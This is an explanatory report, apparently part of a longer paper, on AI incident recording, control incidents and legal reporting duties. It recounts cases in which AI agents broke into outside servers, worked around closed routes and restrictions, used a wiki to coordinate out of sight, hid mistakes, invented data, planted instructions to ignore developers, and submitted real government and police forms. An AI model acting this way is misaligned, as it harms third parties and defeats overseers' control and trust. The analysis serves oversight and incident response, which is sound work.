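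The most serious objection is that a clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports by default, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks and checks the fixes has to keep them for a while. The clearinghouse could delete the prompts once developers have confirmed their fixes, and send unaffected developers only a description.

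Cost is another difficulty. For a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears in 1% of attempts, staff would need about 300 attempts on each model, or 3,000 across ten models. Generating the answers is cheap, but somebody qualified has to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous. Developers would gain influence over these experts by paying them. Writing about incident reports, the Frontier Model Forum warns that an organization able to receive a report isn't necessarily able to act on it. A clearinghouse with a web form and three employees might even delay a fix, because people who reported a flaw would assume that someone was dealing with it.

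A reasonable starting point would be the few jailbreaks that affect several developers and could contribute to mass harm. Individual developers would continue to handle the rest.

### The leaked notes, day by day

A researcher found that assistants from three developers, A, B and C, leak private notes. He sent his reports on 4 November. A's assistant leaked notes in 11 of 20 attempts and C's in 3 of 20. C also publishes its model, and other companies run copies of it in their own note-taking apps.

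| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 4 November | All three developers receive reports, and CERT/CC gets a copy through FLARE-AI. |
| 5 November | A sees the leak in 12 of 20 attempts, treats it as urgent and switches off the assistant's access to notes. |
| 6 November | C sees no leak in ten attempts and closes the report. |
| 9 November | The researcher points out that ten attempts would miss a 15% leak about one time in five. C tries 100 times and sees 14 leaks. |
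| 10 November | CERT/CC gets all three developers and the researcher to agree to publish on 4 December. |
| 13 November | B adds a filter. It stops most leaks but also prevents some users from opening their own notes. |
| 20 November | A restores access with a new rule, outside the model, that the assistant can open only the signed-in user's notes. It sees no leak in 300 attempts and, through CERT/CC, describes the rule to B and C. |
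| 27 November | B replaces its filter with the same rule. C updates its own app and warns the companies it knows are running copies of its model. |
| 1 December | The researcher repeats his test on all three assistants and finds no leaks. |
| 4 December | CERT/CC and the researcher publish. Two companies that run C's model have not yet changed their apps, so the notice tells their customers how to turn the notes feature off. |

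C might never have reopened the case without the researcher's frequency figure. CERT/CC saved B some time by passing on A's solution, which B could not have seen from outside. But even a well-run case leaves some people exposed on publication day. C doesn't have a complete list of who runs its model, and waiting for the last company before publishing would have left everyone else uninformed.

### When developers find flaws in other people's products

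AI models now find vulnerabilities in other companies' software, so AI developers have to report flaws to those companies, as outside researchers do. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (June 2025) requires a security engineer to review anything an automated system finds before the company reports it. This protects software maintainers, many of them volunteers, from large numbers of unchecked machine-written reports. OpenAI then reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with steps to reproduce it where possible.

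OpenAI sets no deadline for publication because, as *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains, its models will probably find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix properly. Anthropic and Project Zero are now shortening their deadlines because attackers can also use AI to find bugs. Their argument is stronger for software that is already in use. A volunteer with 40 reports to handle may need more time, but a default deadline with extensions would serve them as well as no deadline.

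OpenAI normally asks the maker's consent before publishing a vulnerability it has found. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, or the maker does not respond or has not acted with appropriate diligence. It also says it generally will not take part in bug bounty programmes. These are sensible terms for a finder, and much better than those OpenAI offers participants in its own biological bounty, who must sign a secrecy agreement.

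Cryptography is a harder case, since a weakness in a widely used method may affect thousands of products with no single maker to notify. A developer whose model finds such a weakness could inform the government, limit the details to a small group of staff and add safeguards that stop its models from helping anyone develop an attack.

Secrecy is easier to defend for a flaw in a cryptographic method than for most jailbreaks, because replacing the method across the world's software can take years, and even a hint about where the weakness lies could help an attacker. But secrecy means outsiders have to accept the developer's judgement of how severe the flaw is. The makers of affected products need at least enough warning to plan a replacement. OpenAI's policy allows it to inform national response teams and CISA, but doesn't mention the standards bodies that choose the methods product makers use.

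## Recording and investigating an incident

By 4 December, the three developers in the leaked-notes example had changed their assistants, but none knew whether a stranger had ever read a real user's notes. Each would have to search its logs and record any real case it found as an incident. The G7 encourages "appropriate documentation" of reported incidents but has not specified what that should contain.

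### What belongs in a record

A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and compare it with similar cases. Like a report from outside, it needs to state the model's version as well as its name, and how the model was accessed, because the same model can have different safeguards in the developer's own app than in another company's product. For another company's product, the record also needs to include the product's settings, since deployers add their own instructions, filters and data.

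The timeline should show when the failure began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A record with only the date of the tip would not show that nobody at the company had seen it for about two months.

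An incident record should describe what the system did separately from why it did it, because the first explanation may be wrong. For example, a company might record that its pharmacy assistant showed one customer another customer's prescription, and explain that the model confused two surnames. If the investigation finds that the pharmacy's database had merged two accounts, the description is still true and only the explanation needs correcting. The record should also count affected people who never used the system separately from users. It should state what the company changed, how it tested the change, and who will check that the remedy still works after the next model update.

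### The OECD's criteria and a newer template

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for incident reports. It is separate from the OECD's Reporting Framework, the questionnaire about the Hiroshima code. Sidhu and colleagues compared the 29 criteria with draft forms from the European Commission and proposals from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They published their own template in July 2026.

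The OECD's criteria are strongest on the setting of an incident, including how people were using the system, how independently it acted and whether several AI systems interacted. Reporters state whether the system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it, and can choose more specific causes such as human error, deliberate misuse or relying on the system too much. Reporters also specify which groups the incident affected, such as children or businesses. The Commission's draft focuses on users, so an affected person who wasn't using the system, such as a neighbour, might not appear in the report.

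Few people could answer all this in the first week. Sidhu and colleagues therefore split reporting into an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, which share an incident number. Reporters mark each date and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system visibly did in one field, where they are instructed to avoid causal explanations, and put suspected causes in another.

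Some of the template's design choices are odd. It requires the reporter's full name, which rules out anonymous reports, and the model's version, which members of the public can rarely supply. The form for initial and follow-up reports has no separate field for the access route or the remedy. The incident's "end date" is the day the system returned to normal, although the harm may continue long after that, for example because people remember what they read.

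Still, the template seems better suited to the first days of an incident. The OECD's categories would be more useful in the final report, when the facts are clearer and other organisations want to compare cases. The table below shows a follow-up report that the pharmacy chain might write, using the template with added rows for the access route, the remedy and the next steps.

| Field | Entry | Certainty |
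| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Follow-up to incident 147, from the deployer, 6 November | |
| System | Website assistant; model name and version copied from the log | Known |
| Access route | Chat window on the chain's website, for signed-in customers | Known |
| What it did | Showed customers other people's prescriptions | Known |
| Start | 4 September or earlier | Estimated |
| Detection | 3 November, when a customer complained | Known |
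| End | 4 November, when the chain disconnected prescription records | Known |
| Harm | Loss of privacy; one person reports distress | Known |
| People affected | 31 people whose prescriptions others saw, including 12 who had never used the assistant | Estimated |
| Suspected causes | The model confused people with the same surname; the assistant could open any customer's record | Estimated |
| Remedy | The assistant can open only the signed-in customer's record; no leak in 300 tests | Known |
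| Next steps | The developer checks other pharmacies by 20 November; the chain repeats the test after every model update | |

The start date is uncertain because this chain keeps its logs for 60 days, and the oldest log already contains a leak. The count of people affected is therefore a minimum.

### Control incidents

A form like this works for a product that people already use. Developers also have to record what happens inside their own tests, where an agent may do something that nobody asked it to do. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published ten voluntary recommendations for this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The recommendations are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers of such agents.

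The agencies group the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Companies should decide in advance how they will recognise and rate an incident, and should rehearse their response. Detection covers monitoring and checking that the monitors work. During the response, staff collect evidence and stop the unwanted activity, and in recovery they verify their controls before the agents resume. Reporting covers contact with affected parties, the government and the public.

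The agencies define a *control incident* as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The limits may be implicit, and the actions don't have to affect any outsider. A *control near miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

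This threshold is much lower than the OECD's. An agent that gets around a restriction inside its developer's network has caused a control incident even if it does no damage.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an agent follows hostile instructions on a web page to send out private files, or if someone deliberately built a hidden trigger into the model. They distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target.

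The distinction helps investigators decide what to examine. After an attack, they need to find the attacker and the opening the attacker used, but when nobody instructed the agent, they have to look at its training, task and permissions. The distinction also keeps the statistics meaningful, because a rise in attacks doesn't show that agents are becoming harder to control. But staff may not know at first whether anyone instructed the agent, so they have to save the same evidence in both cases and classify the event later.

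| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's servers on its own | Yes | Yes |
| An agent submits a real government form when its task was to fill in a practice copy | Probably | Not necessarily |
| An agent leaks files because hostile text told it to | No | Yes |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and a control stops it | Near miss | Possibly |
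| The pharmacy's assistant gives the wrong dose for a child | No | No |

The second row comes from a real case. Hoefer recounts how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

Even the NSA, one of the three agencies, describes control incidents loosely. Its announcement (NSA, 2026) explains them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Unlike the joint definition, this description would exclude some incidents inside a developer's network and might include attacks. Companies should use the definition in the guidance itself.

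### Evidence, causes and lessons

Staff who find that an agent has overstepped its limits naturally want to stop it and repair the damage, but doing so can destroy evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal published on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes preserving evidence first, before a preferred explanation can "harden into the official account".

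According to Hoefer, the three agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines are a good guide to what that evidence should include: inputs and outputs, the model's version and settings, and a dated history of every change to its training, safeguards and access to tools, including who approved each change. Without the approval records, an investigator could establish that an agent had internet access but not whether anyone had intended it.

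An agent's logs should be stored where the agent can't access them, in a form that reveals any alteration, because a log that the agent can edit is poor evidence about it. The agencies also recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, so staff have to copy the logs elsewhere before that infrastructure is deleted. Repeating the test later can't replace the logs, because an agent may act differently the second time.

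In root-cause analysis, investigators start from the reconstructed events and ask why each was possible. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for incidents involving agents that sorts causes into factors in the system, such as training data, factors in the context, such as the available tools, and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misreading a request. In the visa case, the practice form's failure to load triggered the incident, but an investigator would also want to know why the agent could reach the live website, why it treated a real form as an acceptable replacement, and whether its training had rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the consequences. The agent's written reasoning can help answer the second question, but it may not give the real reason for what the agent did.

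An after-action report then sets out what happened, what worked in the response and what the company will change. The report is most useful if each change has a named person responsible and a deadline, and if someone checks months later whether the changes were made, because otherwise the same problem may recur.

Other people will hold some of the evidence, so the agencies advise developers to create channels for reports of control incidents and for information from affected third parties. These channels have to work for people who don't know that an AI agent was involved. The administrator of an attacked server may have only a network address and a list of times, which the developer can compare with its test records. The administrator couldn't complete a form that required the model's name.

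### How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to, but they seem to have believed that outside systems might contain answers to the test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was an unnamed research prototype, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

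OpenAI had an early chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an outage led staff to discover that the agents had compromised part of OpenAI's own network. By 6 July the company had closed the route they had used. Believing it had solved the problem, it resumed training, but two days later the agents found another way to coordinate and went on to reach Hugging Face. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates that there were even earlier signs.

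OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials its own investigation had turned up. Hugging Face was apparently already dealing with a break-in. Until the two companies talked, OpenAI had the records of the test and Hugging Face had those of the attacked servers, and neither set was enough to explain what had happened.

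Dubach writes that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days. OpenAI's technical report found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within OpenAI, they had been able to read 956 stored secrets. These figures suggest that the logs were detailed enough to reconstruct much of the attack afterwards, although nobody had drawn the right conclusion from them in time.

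At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read 17,600 actions. Developers therefore use other AI systems to monitor their agents. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), Chris Painter, president of the non-profit evaluator METR, told Congress that leading companies now rely almost entirely on such systems. The federal agencies advise against relying on them alone.

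OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that safeguards the company already used in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is reassuring about the products, but it suggests the test was poorly monitored. A developer may have good reason to switch off filters that block answers when it measures what a model can do, but that doesn't justify switching off monitoring for unsafe activity. OpenAI plans better monitoring, including of its models' written reasoning, and a more centralised process for responding to incidents. Centralisation would help if the outage, the earlier signs and the exposed credentials had reached different teams.

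The finding about safeguards is also a judgement made with hindsight. Staff who know what an attack looked like can easily find a monitor that would have caught it, but the next attack may look different. The inquiry also can't show how many other incidents went unnoticed. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

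### Can a company investigate itself?

The developer has to start the investigation, since it has the logs and the people who understand them. But it also has reasons to prefer some conclusions over others. For example, it is less embarrassing to find that the model failed in an unforeseeable way than that a manager decided to resume training too soon.

In its first statement and a later update, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and that an outside security firm, CrowdStrike, had helped to check its account of the breach since the early days. The company also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, to assess how the models had behaved. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

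OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. That week includes many of the key events that led to the breach, and the two organisations know model behaviour best. But the analysis leaves out the earlier warning signs, the outage, the decision to resume training and most of the time before OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI's own report covers the longer period. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but they have to trust OpenAI about much of what its staff decided.

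Critics cited by Johnson object that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. CrowdStrike is such a firm, so its involvement in this case partly addresses the objection. The three agencies advise developers to work with independent auditors. The choice of auditor probably matters less than who sets the auditor's scope. An auditor who could follow the evidence to earlier dates and to management decisions would add much more than one who receives a fixed week of logs.

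Legal risk can discourage candour here, as it may with outside reports. Hoefer points out that an honest account of an incident could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next one. A company worried about this may write a vaguer report. It can partly address the problem by keeping a plain factual timeline that others can see and writing the more speculative discussion of causes separately. The timeline could still be damaging, but it is the part outsiders most need.

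### Privacy and how long to keep logs

Complete logs help investigators but can expose users' private information. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers collect only what they need, obtain consent or remove identifying details, and control who can read the logs. They also cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from anonymised data. In the pharmacy example, even if the chain deleted every name from its logs, the branch, the date and an unusual medicine might be enough to identify a patient in a small town. But an investigator may need those details to work out whose prescription the assistant showed to whom.

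No retention period suits every case. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test, but if a failure in a customer's conversation took as long to notice, Anthropic's 30-day limit on retaining Fable 5 data would already have passed.

A developer can reduce the conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy by keeping some data longer than others. The history of model versions, settings and permissions contains little about users, so the developer can keep it for years. It can delete conversations after a short time unless someone reports a problem, in which case it should keep the relevant ones until the investigation is over. This doesn't help if nobody reports a failure before the conversations are deleted. Keeping all conversations longer might protect a few more users, but it would increase the privacy risk for everyone.

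Privacy is a much weaker reason to limit records of internal tests than records of customer use. A test in which agents attack practice systems usually involves no customer conversations, so the developer can log almost everything.

### When repeated failures are one incident

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant shows the wrong prescription 400 times, and assistants at nine other chains that use the same model each do so 40 times. The developer could report one incident for the one flaw, ten for the ten chains, or 760 for the individual leaks. Sidhu and colleagues note that it is also unclear when an incident begins and ends.

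Counting repeated failures as one incident or as many can change how serious the problem looks. If officials require reports only of incidents that affect at least 500 people, and each leak affects a different person, no single leak reaches the threshold, even if the same flaw affects far more than 500 people in total. A company that always counts repeated failures as one incident can also hide a rising number of victims. The simplest solution is to give the flaw one record that lists the number of deployments, occurrences and people affected, so that others can count in whichever way suits their purpose.

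In the OpenAI case, the choice of where one incident ends and another begins also affects the timeline. If the compromise of OpenAI's own network and the breach of Hugging Face count as one incident, OpenAI detected it early but failed to end it. If they count as two, OpenAI ended the first within days but did not detect the second for a week. Both descriptions are defensible, so a record should at least link the two events.

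### What practitioners lack

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed these problems at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas that need more work. NIST also wants to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, explore new resources for model developers, and clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do.

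At the workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026), which rents computing power to many deployers, said that customers lack logs of prompts and answers, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. It warned in its slides, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist". Amazon sells tools for collecting such data, but the warning is correct. For example, a pharmacy chain that starts logging after the first complaint about a leak can't use those logs to find out when the leak began.

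Some organisations may be unable to carry out their incident response plans. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, told the workshop that few organisations are prepared for AI failures. It runs exercises in which staff practise responding to an invented failure. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a 2025 meeting in Athens, lists similar complaints: people detect incidents too late, companies document their systems inadequately, and the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

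NIST proposed splitting its work into two streams, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction. The second would cover false answers and models that encourage self-harm, so it could also help with the wrong dose, which the October practices do not address. But its focus is on national security and public safety, so a pharmacy's mistakes may not be a priority.

Practitioners also lack a common form. McGregor, who co-wrote the AI Incident Database's guide, listed shared data fields and agreed terms among the tasks for NIST. ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard on what data incident reports should contain, may eventually supply both. According to NIST's slides on the standard, the analysis behind it covers the CVE catalogue, the EU and Californian AI laws, and US systems for reporting problems with medical products and unsafe consumer goods. The consumer systems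 may be the best models for complaints like the wrong dose, because they already take reports from people who know what happened to them but not why the product failed.

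## Telling governments, affected parties and the public

A developer that has investigated an incident must decide whom to tell outside the company, though in some places the law now partly settles this. Reporting duties are in force in the EU and California and will take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. The White House has demanded immediate disclosure, but as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their limits.

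### Who must report what, and how fast

| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models tell the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | Law, in force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories tell the AI Office | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, in use |
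| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law, in force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers tell the state | California's definition, or essentially the same one | 72 hours | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
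| White House task force | Developers tell federal officials | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | A demand; officials are designing the process |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI tells the public | Misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend | 6 business days, or 12 after a minor investigation; no fixed target for larger ones | Voluntary, announced in September 2026 |

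Sidhu and colleagues quote the EU's legal definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights", or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so a near miss doesn't count.

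The Act doesn't set reporting deadlines in days for general-purpose models. The code of practice does, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory's time to report starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. After the first report, it must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code's deadlines are easy to confuse with those in Article 73 of the Act, which are two, ten and 15 days and apply to high-risk AI systems.

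California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm follows from "the materialisation of a catastrophic risk";
- a developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

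California's statute sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's legislators first set the RAISE Act's thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but then adopted California's definition.

The EU and California can require developers to report different incidents. Suppose a child dies after a parent follows the pharmacy assistant's advice on a dose. If the assistant runs on one of the most capable models, a developer that signed the EU code would have ten days to report the death. In California it probably wouldn't have to report the death at all, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below what the law counts as a catastrophe. If a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone, the developer might have to report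 that in California but probably not in the EU.

A comparison of the two laws that Schwab and colleagues summarise found three gaps: no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. The second gap would matter for a flaw like the pharmacy assistant's, which causes many small leaks.

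### The Hugging Face breach under both laws

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July 2026, but nobody was hurt. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. That seems a correct reading of SB 53. The agents did find a new way to coordinate after OpenAI had closed the first, which could count as getting around controls, but the law's fourth category of reportable incident also requires deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold.

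OpenAI notified the AI Office, although it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the four kinds of harm. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report this breach but that developers may not have to report future ones.

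It is also debatable whether developers' duties under the Act apply to a model still in testing, because those duties start when the developer places a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. One of the models in the Hugging Face case was a research prototype. If it had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting.

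The AI Office has begun requesting information from companies, although lawyers still disagree. The Commission confirmed the first requests in late August, and Huxiu reported that they went to more than 30 companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The office's requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

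OpenAI seems to read its EU duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on two other cases. In one, its agents used a German wiki as a message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with the company.

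The wiki case is a good test of the definitions because it was so unusual. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into either category. A regulator would want to hear early about agents that find an unsupervised place to talk to each other, but a definition based on harm will miss such cases however short its deadlines are.

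### Visa forms, a false tip and the start of the clock

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live US government website. This would probably count as a control incident as the US agencies use the term. It meets no part of California's definition, and it does not appear to have caused any of the EU's four harms, since the State Department processed none of the applications.

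The false tip to the Philadelphia police is similar. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used the tip form to claim that it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to a real person, but even then neither law would have required a report unless the tip led to serious harm.

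The table below gives the dates for these cases and two others.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Officials or affected organisation told | Public told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July 2026 | About a week later | At about the same time, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | 21 July |
| An Anthropic model enters an outside organisation's systems | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
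| An Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August 2026 | By early October | By 9 October | 9 October |
| An Anthropic model sends the false tip | 18 July 2026 | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

Hoefer observes that there are at least three ways to count the delay in the police case. The police counted from the event, and called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The legal deadlines count from discovery. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip and then perhaps one or two weeks to tell the police. If the law had covered the case, Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline. With a 24-hour deadline, the police would have heard only about a week sooner.

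Shorter deadlines therefore do little when detection is slow. They can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, because it only has to report the ones it finds. The January case in the table came to light only because Anthropic was collecting records for an outside evaluator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the model also had internet access.

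The date of discovery can be disputed. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its July disclosure, Rep. Casar's office asks whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a security firm, saw anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic. The office says Anthropic did not answer this question the first time. If an engineer sees strange traffic in June and a manager understands it in July, a company can honestly give either date. A law could remove some of this ambiguity by starting the reporting period when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and by requiring the company to record both the first warning sign and the date it reached a conclusion.

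### The White House task force

After Anthropic disclosed these cases in October, the White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that developers report such incidents "immediately" and repair any harm without delay. Hoefer recounts that the task force held its first formal meeting soon afterwards and assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches and other incidents to the federal government.

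The demand is broader than any of the laws, and it clearly covers the visa applications and the false tip. But it has no threshold, so taken literally it would also cover every jailbreak of every chat assistant. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means after the event, after the first suspicion or after the end of an inquiry. The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, published the day after Michael's appointment, are clearer about what counts, and they create channels for developers to send those agencies information on control incidents and near misses. Until Michael's process exists, a developer that wants to comply would do best to use the agencies' definition and report before its investigation is complete.

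### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour. Outsiders had revealed the wiki incident less than two weeks earlier. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, summarise the six reports:

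- An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developers' messages into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model looked for other people's exposed credentials, and then made up earnings figures that it could not find.
- Models twice put data or an image on public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
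- Models used an internal software repository to exchange answers between training runs that should have been separate.
- Agents working together put a workbook on a public site, despite instructions to use only local files.

Probably none of these would have triggered a legal duty. The first two come closest, because California's fourth category covers models that deceive their developer. But the deception must show a greater risk of catastrophe, and hiding an error in a data set hardly does. OpenAI's framework is therefore valuable mainly because it leads to disclosures that no current law would require. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

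Under the framework, any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI should publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The deadlines presumably run from the decision about the track, so they don't include the weeks or months before anyone notices a case.

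The slower third track generally applies to complex cases involving third parties, and it has no fixed time target. This is the weakest part of the framework, because these are the cases in which people outside the company most need a warning. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but that security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details. A firm deadline for the initial notice would remove most of the problem, even if the notice gave only the date and the kind of system affected.

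The dates of the six incidents also show how long such behaviour can go unreported. OpenAI says the behaviour was observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025. Both statements can be true if OpenAI took more than four months to notice that case.

Anthropic has instead published occasional reports on groups of incidents. It disclosed three intrusions into outside organisations on 30 July, and a fourth on 9 September. After finding the fourth, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents that the company considers much less severe than the four intrusions and says had minimal effects. Models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive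 forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

Anthropic was right to publish the milder cases, because readers can now judge the rating for themselves, though with little detail. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. The risk of exposing a vulnerability is a good reason to keep details from the public until it is fixed, as coordinated disclosure already does, but it does not justify a delay in telling the affected organisation.

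### The people affected come last

The reporting duties in the table are to officials or, in OpenAI's case, to the public. None requires telling the organisation whose server an agent entered or the person whose data it saw. Other laws cover some of these cases. EU data-protection law, for example, can require a company to tell people about a serious leak of their personal data, which should help the neighbour in the pharmacy example but would not have helped the Philadelphia police.

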